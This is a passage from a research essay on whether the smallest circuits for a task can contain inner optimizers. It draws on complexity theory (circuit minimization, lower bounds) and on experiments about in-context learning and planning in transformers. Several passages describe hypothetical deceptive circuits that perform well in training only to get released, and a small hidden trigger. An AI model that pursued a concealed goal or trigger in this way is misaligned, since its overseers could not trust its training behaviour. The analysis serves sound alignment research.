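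Vendrov and Wentworth also disagreed about what counts as search. Vendrov excluded Gaussian elimination, which evaluates no alternatives, and called human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people may consider only a few dozen possibilities directly. Wentworth thought the number of possibilities didn't matter, because the arguments about inner optimizers concern the general ability to solve problems. A small circuit with that ability might be able to pursue many goals, even if testing candidates one by one would take too many gates.

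### Control without search

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) divides optimizers into two kinds. Selection means trying many options and keeping the best, so only the final choice matters, while control means steering towards a result when every action counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has to keep correcting its course because it can't fly every possible path and then choose one, and it may make those corrections with a formula instead of a search.

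One system can both search and act as a controller. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move, but it usually chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. Demski noted that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and the arguments about how many gates search needs both cover selection but not control. A circuit that turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a target needs only enough gates to compare two numbers. It doesn't test candidates, so minimality is no reason to expect it to be removed.

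Demski thought a downstream inner optimizer would be more likely to search, because it has to plan. An upstream one might be only a controller, which could still cause serious harm by steering towards the wrong thing but wouldn't plan a betrayal. Demski later wrote that showing how to eliminate inner optimizers that search would be significant progress, even though controllers might remain a problem in practice.

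A controller can also copy the behaviour of a system that searches. For example, a driver who follows the road map table's directions from town to town will reach any destination by the shortest route, although the circuit never compares two routes. Demski made the same point about the hostile game opponent. A minimal circuit might not search as the opponent does, but it could have the same policy, which Demski considered "exactly as concerning".

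Vendrov had a similar worry about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero searches through tens of thousands of positions before it moves. It also has a network that suggests moves, and DeepMind trained this network to imitate the results of the search. Vendrov doubted that the network runs a search of its own, but thought it might still fail in new situations in the ways a search would.

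How much of the danger carries over to the copy depends on how the copy behaves outside training. If a road closes, a planner with an up-to-date map will find a way around it, while the table will keep sending drivers to the closed road. A hostile planner could likewise find a new route to its goal when circumstances change, but a table of its old decisions could not. Most minimal circuits for complicated tasks would fall between a table and a planner, because they use fewer gates by replacing many separate decisions with general rules. Those rules might reproduce some of the planner's behaviour on inputs that were not in training.

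## Could the question be stated precisely and proved?

A table of a planner's decisions gives the same outputs as the planner without comparing any plans. Whether the table counts as an inner optimizer depends on whether the term describes a circuit's outputs or how it computes them. In *Open question*, Christiano called "understanding what we are talking about" the most serious difficulty. His second was that a circuit may be too tangled to analyse. A further difficulty, from complexity theory, is that it is very hard to prove that a circuit is the smallest for its task.

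### Testing what a circuit does

A behavioural test examines only how outputs depend on inputs. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, finds agents by causal experiment, based on the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. The experimenter draws a graph of the variables in a situation, adds a "mechanism" node for each variable to represent the rule by which it responds to the others, and then changes one mechanism at a time. If changing what an action leads to also changes the rule for choosing that action, that is a sign of an agent.

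A circuit that turns on the heater when a room is too cold fails the test, because it would still turn the heater on in the cold if someone rewired it to cool the room. If Christiano's outer search runs again after the rewiring, it will return the opposite rule. The rule has then changed in response to its effects, but only because the search adapted. If that counted as passing, the four-gate majority circuit would pass too, because a search with the scoring reversed would return a different circuit.

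A finished circuit can pass on its own only if its input describes the effects of its outputs. A route planner that receives the current road lengths would pass, and so would an impossibly large lookup table with the same outputs.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, objects that this method can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. It replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To compute it, one guesses a system's goal and predicts its choices by assuming it favours options that serve that goal. The strength of this preference is set to whatever best fits the system's behaviour. The score is how much better these predictions are than a uniform random guess.

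Suppose a circuit repeatedly chooses between two paths, only one of which leads to an exit. If it always takes the path to the exit, the goal of reaching exits predicts every choice, and the score is one bit per choice, the maximum for two options. If it takes that path 80% of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits, and at 50% it is zero. A deceptive circuit that reaches every exit in training only because good performance will get it released also scores one bit.

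In the maze where every door is red, the goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" get the same score throughout training. But if the circuit has to choose between a blue door and a red object, and always goes to the object, "reach red things" scores one bit and "reach doors" scores zero. The measure can therefore reveal a wrong goal, provided that someone thinks of that goal and tests the circuit on the right inputs. The goal also has to concern something the outputs bring about, because otherwise every circuit would get the maximum score for the goal of producing whatever it produces.

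Neither measure depends on circuit size. If a task fixes the answer to every possible input, all correct circuits behave identically, so each measure rates the smallest the same as the rest. Under a behavioural definition, size can therefore affect the answer to Christiano's question only when training leaves some inputs out. The question is then what the smallest circuit does on those inputs.

### Testing how a circuit works

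*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal structure, which must include a search. To apply this definition to a circuit, someone has to specify which gates hold the candidates, which compute their scores and which select the best one.

A loose rule for what counts as an optimizer makes the question trivial. An OR gate outputs the larger of its two input bits, so it could count as comparing two scores and returning the best. Suppose a circuit receives a score of 0 or 1 for each of eight candidates and must output the highest score. Seven OR gates can do this, and no circuit can do it with fewer, because all eight inputs matter and each gate merges at most two signals into one. This circuit is provably minimal, and under the loose rule it is an optimizer, though not the kind that people were worried about.

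A strict rule for what counts as an optimizer might require many copies of an evaluator, each scoring a different candidate. But minimizing a circuit tends to destroy such copies. If two gates in different copies always agree in training, minimization can remove one of them. If a candidate is fixed in advance, its bits are constants, and the gates that read them simplify differently in each copy. After enough of these changes, a circuit that began as a plain search might have no recognizable evaluator left, though it would still make the same choices.

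A useful structural definition must exclude the seven OR gates and still recognize a compressed search. It might require the circuit's parts to be reusable, for example that changing a few wires would make the circuit pursue a different goal equally well. This would fit Wentworth's idea of general search, but "a few" and "equally well" would have to be quantified, and being minimal doesn't require a circuit to store its goal in one place.

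### Scrambled circuits

Once inner optimizers are defined, the natural way to prove that minimal circuits contain none would be to describe a procedure that turns any circuit containing one into a smaller circuit that does the task equally well.

Christiano's second difficulty is that the circuit may be obfuscated. Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that it gives the same outputs but no efficient procedure can recover how it works. An efficient procedure that found and removed the circuit's reasoning about whether to perform well would undo the obfuscation, so no such procedure can work on every circuit.

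Obfuscated circuits are an obstacle to one kind of proof, but they aren't evidence that the claim is false, because obfuscation adds gates and the original circuit does the same task with fewer. A reader of the post suggested proving the claim for unobfuscated circuits and then extending it to the rest. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to believe the claim, but didn't think it would work as a proof, because obfuscated circuits aren't a separate class that can be set aside. They only illustrate how tangled a circuit can be. Another circuit might be just as tangled without anyone having obfuscated it, so there would be no smaller original to compare it with.

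A proof can avoid this problem by showing only that a smaller circuit exists, as the earlier proof about constant gates does. If training covers all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of 100 input bits, nobody can check whether a particular gate's output ever changes, but the proof still works because it doesn't require finding the constant gate.

### What the smallest circuit depends on

Smallest circuits also appear in the theory of obfuscation. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak and colleagues considered a modest goal for a scrambler. Given two circuits of equal size that compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell from the output which one was scrambled. They observed that a scrambler with unlimited time can easily achieve this by replacing each circuit with the smallest one that computes the same function, taking the first in some fixed order if several tie. Both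 circuits then produce the same output, so nobody can tell from it which one went in.

Suppose one program simply answers questions, while another works out each time that answering serves its own plans. If their answers agree on every possible input, they have the same first smallest circuit, so that circuit can't contain the second program's reasoning merely because the program used it. If the circuit does contain an optimizer, that optimizer is part of the smallest way to compute those answers, and it would also appear if one started from the program that simply answers.

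When the task fixes only the training answers, the first smallest circuit depends only on the training inputs, the required answers and the tie-breaking order, and again not on any program someone might have written for the task. But the two programs may now disagree on inputs outside training, where the smallest circuit might behave like the honest program, the scheming one, or neither. In the majority example where the first two bits always agree, the first smallest circuit is the wire from a, which comes before the wire from b only because ties are broken alphabetically.

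So the observation rules out a hidden plan left over from some earlier program. It doesn't rule out a circuit like Dai's, whose desire for food comes from the training task and the shortage of gates, or make the smallest circuit easy to read.

### The difficulty of finding smallest circuits

Another approach would be to find some minimal circuits and look inside them, but this is feasible only for tiny ones. With ten input bits and AND, OR and NOT gates, there are about 6 × 10⁵⁰ ways to write down a 20-gate circuit one gate at a time. Ignoring the order of the gates still leaves at least 10³² circuits.

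A cleverer method may not help much. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is to decide, given the complete table of a function's outputs and a number s, whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. It is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because anyone can test a proposed circuit against the table. According to *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025), it was still unknown whether the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

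Allender, Ilango and Vafa (2021), in *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, explain why it has been so hard to determine how difficult it is to compute the size of a minimal circuit. A fast algorithm for this problem would mean that there are no secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and which much of cryptography relies on. A standard proof that the problem is NP-hard would show that the complexity classes EXP and ZPP are different, which was beyond the techniques available when they wrote.

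More is known about the versions closest to Christiano's question. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, proved that circuit minimization is NP-hard when the answers have several bits. The difficulty comes from the ways a circuit can share intermediate results between outputs. For example, the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and computing each one separately takes a number of gates proportional to n, for a total proportional to n³. A circuit that computes all the entries together can share work between them and needs far fewer gates.

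They also discuss the version that matches training, where the problem gives only a list of inputs with their required answers. This version is also NP-hard, and earlier work in learning theory contained a simpler proof. A related result connects finding small circuits with learning. An efficient way to tell whether the answers to random inputs came from a small circuit or from coin flips would give an efficient way to learn small circuits from examples.

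A third version gives the full table with some entries left blank. Ilango first showed that this version is hard if the exponential time hypothesis holds. Hirahara later proved that it is NP-hard without assuming that hypothesis.

This difference began to matter in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the hypothesis, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n), which is still far more than polynomial but grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c above zero. This removes the premise of Ilango's argument but doesn't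 affect Hirahara's result.

This hardness doesn't affect Christiano's outer search, which has unlimited time, but it does affect anyone who wants to present a counterexample. They can show that a small circuit exists by displaying it, but the proof that no smaller one works may be enormous. Because the version with a list of training examples is NP-hard, some training sets have a smallest circuit with no reasonably short proof that it is minimal, unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A general theorem about all minimal circuits might avoid the problem, since it wouldn't have to identify any of them.

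### Proving that nothing smaller exists

*A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recounts Claude Shannon's proof that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 50,000 gates for 20 bits. The proof relies on the fact that there are far fewer small circuits than functions.

Counting doesn't help with Hubinger's premise, because it shows that hard functions are common without identifying one. A task that a small learner can do is also not a typical function, since the learner is a small circuit for it. Someone would have to prove that this task has no smaller circuit of another kind.

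The usual way to prove a lower bound on circuit size for a particular function is gate elimination. One fixes an input bit to 0 or 1 and shows that several gates then become unnecessary in any circuit for the function. If fixing each of n bits removes at least three gates, the circuit must have had at least about 3n. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) reports that it took more than thirty years for anyone to exceed Blum's bound of 3n, after which Li and Yang reached 3.1n and Mishra and Santhanam about 4n. The paper raises the bound for one standard encoding of 3-SAT from n − 1 to about 2.4n.

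Suppose a learner with a million gates does a task with 10,000 input bits. Proving that it is the smallest circuit for the task would require a lower bound of 100 gates per input bit. A lower bound of 4 gates per input bit rules out only circuits with fewer than about 40,000 gates.

In November 2026, a different method produced a proof that the number of gates needed to compute a certain easily computed function grows at least in proportion to n(log n)^η for some η above zero. This was the first such bound to grow faster than any multiple of n. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits it to Weis, who applied an OpenAI result about checking whether the items in a list are all different.

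The proof doesn't give a value for η. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, confirmed by computer that the OpenAI result carries over to ordinary circuits, but lists the value of η as an open question. If η were 0.1, the extra factor for a million input bits would be about 1.35. A factor of that size is a breakthrough in complexity theory, but far too small to show that a task needs a million-gate learner.

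Stronger bounds exist for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent, a quantity defined much like a matrix's determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which was still unproved at the time. Zhou points out that the result doesn't carry over directly to Boolean circuits, which only have to give the right answers on bits, while an algebraic circuit has to compute the formula itself.

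Even less is known about neural networks. A rough discrete model of a neural network is a threshold circuit, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), proving that some explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in a depth-two threshold circuit is still an open problem.

### How reliable are beliefs about the cheapest method?

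Without proofs, both sides rely on judgement. Shah expects direct heuristics to be smaller than a learner, and Hubinger expects some tasks to favour learning. Events in 2026 are a reason for caution about such judgements, even when many experts share them.

Besides the exponential time hypothesis, Zhou recounts that algorithms faster than researchers had assumed possible have refuted the clique and hyperclique hypotheses. The clique hypothesis concerns the time needed to find cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The hyperclique hypothesis concerns the time needed to find a similar pattern in more general networks.

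OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω with ω = 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that ω is 2. The same post describes an OpenAI proof that the Fourier transform needs close to N√(log N) linear gates. The standard method had taken about N log N operations since the 1960s.

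Researchers had studied these problems for decades. Nobody has looked nearly as closely at the smallest circuit for labelling photos from a thousand examples, so we should be even less confident about whether it learns.

### What a theorem or a counterexample could look like

The most direct theorem would be that if a circuit meets the training standard and contains a downstream inner optimizer, some smaller circuit also meets the standard. The constant-gate proof establishes this for optimizers whose decision to perform well is computed by a single gate. A full proof would also have to cover decisions spread over many gates that all vary. Dai's example suggests that the claim is false for upstream optimizers, so they would need a different theorem, if one exists.

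A theorem would also be more useful if it covered nearly minimal circuits, since no practical training method finds the exact minimum. The constant-gate proof does extend to them. Suppose a circuit is 50 gates larger than the minimum. It can have at most 50 constant gates, because replacing them all at once leaves its training outputs unchanged, and replacing more than 50 would produce a circuit smaller than the minimum. But 50 gates are enough for a trigger, since 49 AND gates can check that 50 particular bits are all 1, and one more gate can connect that check to the output.

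A behavioural theorem could leave out the circuit's structure. It might limit how high a smallest circuit can score, outside training, for any goal other than the intended one. The theorem would need a condition on the task, since the circuit in the maze example could get the maximum score for the goal "reach red things". The earlier attempts to define a "generic" task show how hard it is to find a condition that isn't too strong or too weak.

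Christiano's fallback was to state the worry precisely and show that it doesn't apply to minimal circuits. This looks feasible for the worry about Solomonoff induction, which relies on reasoning not being penalized for the computation it uses, but neither Dai's example nor Hubinger's learner relies on that.

One could prove a counterexample without identifying the smallest circuit, by finding a training set and a number s such that some circuit with at most s gates passes training, and all such circuits misbehave in the same way outside the training set. The smallest circuit that passes training must then misbehave too, whatever its internal structure.

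The earlier task, detecting when exactly one of two bits is 1 after training that never sets both to 1, is a small example. Trying every circuit with at most one gate shows that only a single OR gate passes training, so any passing circuit that small wrongly outputs 1 when both bits are 1. To answer Christiano's question, an example would need the forced mistake to be the competent pursuit of another goal. Someone would then have to prove that every well-behaved circuit for the task needs more than s gates. This is again a lower bound for a particular task, at a scale where known methods can prove very little.

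## What have experiments on trained networks found?

None of the experiments on learning and planning inside neural networks finds a true minimal circuit. Gradient descent adjusts a network of fixed size, so it never has to find the version with the fewest gates. The experiments can still test the argument's premises by examining whether networks switch from storing tasks to learning them as the number of tasks grows, whether ordinary training produces a learning algorithm or a planner, and whether extra computation can make up for a shortage of parameters.

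### Memorizing or learning as tasks multiply

Trained networks can often learn a task from examples in their input without changing their parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, is the closest they come to Hubinger's circuit, which must learn from scratch on every input.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem simple enough that the best answers are known. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a target, which is the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. It has to predict the target for a new set of eight numbers. The researchers trained on a fixed pool of tasks, with fresh examples every time, and varied the size of the pool up to about a million tasks.

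The experiment compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first stores every task in the training pool and averages them, giving each task a weight of exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. No predictor does better on the training pool.

The other is ridge regression, which ignores the pool and estimates the hidden weights from the examples:

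w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This formula is the best predictor for new tasks drawn from the same bell curve as the pool.

Suppose each task has just one weight, the pool contains the weights 1 and 3, and a new task has weight 2.5. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments, and all four examples have input 1 and target 2.5. The memorizer counts the stored 3 almost nine million times as heavily as the stored 1, so its estimate is 3.00. Ridge regression gives 10/4.25, or about 2.35, which is closer to 2.5.

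With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorizer's. With larger pools, its error moved towards that of ridge regression. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same pool made the network more like the memorizer below that range and more like ridge regression above it, even though the memorizer would have had a lower training loss. In a smaller network, this threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Penalizing large parameters lowered the threshold in the main network.

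This is the direction Hubinger's argument predicts, but the numbers don't match a crossover in circuit size. Scoring one stored task directly against 16 examples takes 144 multiplications, eight for each prediction and one to square each error. Ridge regression takes roughly 900. On this rough count, ridge regression is already smaller than the memorizer with seven tasks in the pool. With 16,384 tasks, the memorizer needs about 2.4 million multiplications.

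However, the smaller method can be the minimal circuit only if it is accurate enough. If the circuit must match the memorizer's accuracy on the pool, ridge regression isn't accurate enough, and the smallest circuit has to store something about the tasks. Ridge regression is sufficient when the requirement is a little looser and the pool is large.

These findings also complicate Hubinger's first premise, which requires a learner that searches. The memorizer searches, by scoring a list of candidates against the examples. Ridge regression instead solves a system of equations, which it can do by Gaussian elimination. As the pool grows, the network moves towards ridge regression, which learns more but searches less.

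### What sets the threshold

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treated a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of a memorizer's and a generalizer's. The weights depend on the log odds in favour of the memorizer:

log odds = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity. The researchers fitted γ, α and an exponent β that rescales the complexities. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizer. The loss term grows with more training, and the memorizer can then replace the generalizer. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK with the same loss advantage would quadruple the training needed for this to happen.

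With only these three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the behaviour of transformers on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. In regression, it accounted for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula represented as a weaker penalty on complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, which measures description length rather than gate count. The distinction matters little here because storing another task both lengthens the description and adds gates. A test to separate the two measures would need a short program that runs for a long time and a longer one that runs quickly. The researchers also assumed a simple link between a predictor's complexity and how hard it is to implement in a transformer, which they regard as a crucial limitation.

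*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports evidence of two thresholds, with different causes, in the number of tasks used for training. The tasks were ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the transformer had two layers. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorized them. With more, it first learned to predict unfamiliar chains and only later memorized the training set. The researchers expect that it would never memorize the training set if it had more than roughly 7,000 chains. They estimated that figure by extrapolating how the delay before memorization grows, and another method gave about 5,000.

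The threshold near 94 depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold. This change didn't affect the network's size or what it could compute, so the threshold can't simply mark the point where one solution becomes smaller than the other. Speeding up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold.

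The threshold near 7,000 probably reflects limited capacity. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions cut the limit by a factor of ten. This comes closer to the crossover between a lookup table and a learner, but a network of fixed size still isn't penalized for storing chains until it reaches capacity.

Gibson and colleagues also traced how the network makes its predictions. It generalizes using an induction head, a two-layer circuit. The first layer attaches a copy of the previous state to each state. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. After the sequence A, B, A, C, A, it would give B and C equal chances. The circuit works much like the procedure for predicting rain that only counts what followed similar days, and it doesn't test candidate models.

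To memorize, the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states and averages the codes into a single vector that identifies the chain. It then uses that vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain, the network predicted as if it were seeing the other chain. This is good evidence that the network uses the vector rather than merely containing it.

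### Learning as unfinished memorization

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same switch in much simpler systems. A kernel machine learns only how to weight fixed features of its input, so it cannot build new internal circuits. On the regression task, it still went through the first two stages expected of a transformer, first predicting from the average training task and then doing well on new tasks. According to the theory, it would eventually memorize the pool of training tasks. Related networks with fixed random features, which could train on more data, did begin to memorize.

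The explanation is that both ideal predictors can be approximated by sums of polynomial terms, and the kernel machine learns the low-degree terms first. If the pool's average task is zero, the terms up to degree three give this prediction for a new input x:

prediction = c Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The sum runs over the examples, xᵢ · x measures how well an example's input lines up with the new one, and c is a constant. This formula approximates ridge regression. The higher-degree terms, which the machine learns later, pull its answers towards the stored tasks. On this account, a system that appears to have learned how to learn is still partway through memorizing its tasks.

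The number of tasks was not decisive either. Turnbull and Simon found that a network with fixed random features generalized almost perfectly from a pool of just four tasks, arranged symmetrically in three dimensions. It had not started to memorize after a billion training samples. They then trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. With ordinary random pools, the transformers generalized and then memorized. When they reduced to zero a statistic that measures one way a pool departs from a bell curve, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training. Reducing the statistic to 30% of its usual size delayed memorization.

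A larger random pool resembles a bell curve more closely, which helps explain why Raventós and colleagues saw a threshold in the number of tasks. But there is no general number of tasks at which networks start to learn. It is also unclear whether memorization eventually returns. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks with very large pools drift slowly towards the memorizer, while Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift above their threshold, even with four times the usual training.

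The formula is the part of this work most relevant to minimal circuits, because it shows that a learner can be tiny. With 16 examples of eight numbers each, it takes about 136 multiplications, fewer than the direct memorizer needs to score a single stored task. It is also crude at that length, recovering on average only 64% of the hidden weights' size, compared with 96% when it has 96 examples in three dimensions. Christiano's outer search might well choose such a formula if the standard were loose enough, but the formula seems unlikely to contain a scheming policy.

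### Do transformers run optimization algorithms?

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, make the most direct claim to have found inner optimizers. They trained transformers to predict the next element of sequences generated by simple mathematical systems. In the easiest case, each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, and the matrix changes from sequence to sequence. The network has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far.

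The proposed inner objective is the total squared error of a candidate matrix Φ on the states already seen:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

One step of gradient descent on this error, starting from Φ = 0 with step size η, gives Φ = η Σ sₜ₊₁sₜᵀ. The prediction for what follows the current state s is then Φs = η Σ sₜ₊₁(sₜ · s). This is a sum over past successor states, each weighted by the dot product of its predecessor with s. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum exactly.

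For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the known transitions are from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4. Multiplying the two numbers in each transition and adding the products gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the predicted next number is 2 × 4 = 8.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single trained layer of this kind nearly matched one step of gradient descent in both its performance and the pattern of its parameters. In networks with six such layers, an expression with 16 parameters per attention head reproduced the behaviour of the original 3,200. In standard transformers with seven attention layers, the target became easier to decode from the internal activity with each layer, and the error fell almost as it did over seven steps of the researchers' proposed algorithm. This match is more convincing because they tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to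 imitate the network.

The researchers also built a layer that solves the least-squares problem directly. A two-layer network with this layer outperformed the seven-layer transformer. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that a direct solution can replace a longer process of improvement, though the number of layers only roughly indicates the number of gates.

It is less clear whether one step of gradient descent should count as optimization. The sum that the single layer computes has the same form as Turnbull and Simon's degree-three formula, which arises in machines that can't form new circuits. One can describe the same computation as a learning step or as a polynomial. The layer never calculates the squared errors of two matrices and compares them. A deep network that improves its estimate layer by layer is a better candidate, but it still doesn't clearly meet the definition in *Risks from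 Learned Optimization*, which requires a search and an explicitly represented objective.

Other researchers have questioned how far the result extends. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning with real gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on natural text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The paper concludes that their equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) notes that a network that can express an algorithm won't necessarily learn it in training, and that the simplified models leave out several components of standard transformers.

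*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a single-layer transformer trained on a teacher that used gradient descent learned normalized gradient descent instead. The normalized version keeps the gradient's direction but ignores its length, so gradients of (3, 4) and (30, 40) lead to the same step. Training therefore produced an inner algorithm that nobody had demonstrated to the network. This is a small, harmless case of an outer process failing to pass on its own method, and the difference is in the algorithm rather than the goal.

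### Planning in games

Regression can be solved without comparing plans, so games are a better place to look for inner search. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) credit Guez and colleagues with showing in 2019 that a recurrent network can learn planning-like computations from reward alone, without a separate model of its environment. They also cite 2025 work by Bush and colleagues on planning-like behaviour in such networks. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered is another example.

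A network described as "planning-like" might lay out several routes, score them and take the best, or it might extend a single route using learned rules and repair it when it hits a wall. Both kinds of network would improve with more time to compute, and both could represent moves well before making them, but only the first clearly compares candidates.

Decoding a plan from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study of AlphaZero in which researchers trained simple probes to read chess concepts from the network's middle layers. A probe that appears to detect king safety might instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which is closely related. Even if the layers do contain the information, the network may not use it.

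Intervening is more informative, as when Gibson and colleagues swapped one chain's vector for another's. The equivalent in Sokoban would be to alter a decoded plan. If the pushes changed to match, that would show that the plan guides behaviour. To show that the network compares plans, researchers would also need to find a plan it rejected, raise that plan's score and see the network choose it.

Failing to find candidate plans in a network wouldn't prove that it doesn't search. It might search through constraints instead, as in Wentworth's account of general search. In an example from NicholasKees and janus, a chess player looks for threats that every good plan has to answer, and so never lists the bad plans. A probe trained to find whole sequences of moves would miss this kind of search.

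### Repeating a computation instead of adding parameters

Ghugare and colleagues' own experiments concern a different premise, that a small network can do more by computing for longer. Their network passes its input through one block several times, using the same parameters each time. On every pass, the block mixes its old internal state with a new proposal:

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × proposal

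The block computes f, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each part of the state. With f at 0.75, an old state of 0 and a proposal of 1 give a new state of 0.25. If f and the proposal stay the same, the next pass brings the state to about 0.44.

The researchers tested the network on two kinds of puzzle and on simulated robotics and navigation tasks. In the box puzzles, which resemble Sokoban, an agent carries boxes to targets. For these puzzles, the network had about 500,000 parameters, compared with 3 million for a residual network, a standard deep design with separate parameters in every layer. When the puzzles required moving four boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, the network solved 97% of them with five passes through its repeated block, while the residual network solved 58% and an ordinary feedforward network solved 37%.

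They also tested the networks on puzzles that needed more moves than any in training. The repeated block did better than the feedforward network on all six tests and better than the residual network on four. More passes through the block usually improved performance, though on the box puzzles it often peaked at five passes.

The extra computation helped mainly by expanding what the agent could compute, and less by letting it explore better and so collect better training data. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a second agent on data collected by the first. When both used one pass, the second agent solved 38% of ordinary box puzzles and 3% of longer ones. When only the second agent used five passes, these figures rose to 81% and 44%. Giving the first agent five passes as well raised the second agent's success on ordinary puzzles to 97% but did not improve it on longer ones.

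These results aren't evidence about minimal circuits. The repeated block has few parameters, but a circuit would need a copy of its gates for each pass. The feedforward network had about as many parameters as the repeated block, but it used less computation than the network that repeated the block and did worse. The residual network used about twice as much computation as the network with the repeated block and usually did worse too. Neither parameters nor computation alone predicts which network will generalize. The design of the block also matters, since repeating a residual block didn't bring the same gains.

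Ghugare and colleagues also prove that, for some tasks, policies with a tight limit on running time match the best policy throughout training but do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. The proof uses specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are. But it does show that a limit on computation can force a system to rely on shortcuts that fail outside training.

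None of this shows that the network searches. The other puzzle, Lights Out, is a grid of switches in which pressing one flips it and its neighbours. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice undoes it, so the puzzle amounts to a system of linear equations. A four-by-five grid gives 20 equations, which Gaussian elimination can solve without trying candidate solutions. The repeated block solved 72% of these puzzles, while the other two networks solved less than 1%. The block may have learned an efficient calculation, a search or a mixture of the two. It made the same number of passes for every position, so it couldn't use more passes on harder ones.

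### From learning to a goal of its own

A network can learn or search without having a goal of its own, and if it does have one, that goal can match the training objective. Christiano and Hubinger worry about the narrower case of a network whose inner objective differs from the training objective.

The studies of task pools show that networks learn from their inputs. Unlike the others, Gibson and colleagues identified circuits and intervened on them, but those circuits count, recognize and retrieve, and they found no inner objective. The Sokoban work suggests that training can produce planning, while Ghugare and colleagues show only that more computation helps.

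Von Oswald and colleagues make the best case for an inner objective, that of fitting the sequence so far. This objective serves the training objective of predicting what comes next, and the evidence for it comes from artificial sequences. The result on normalized gradient descent doesn't show a different objective either.

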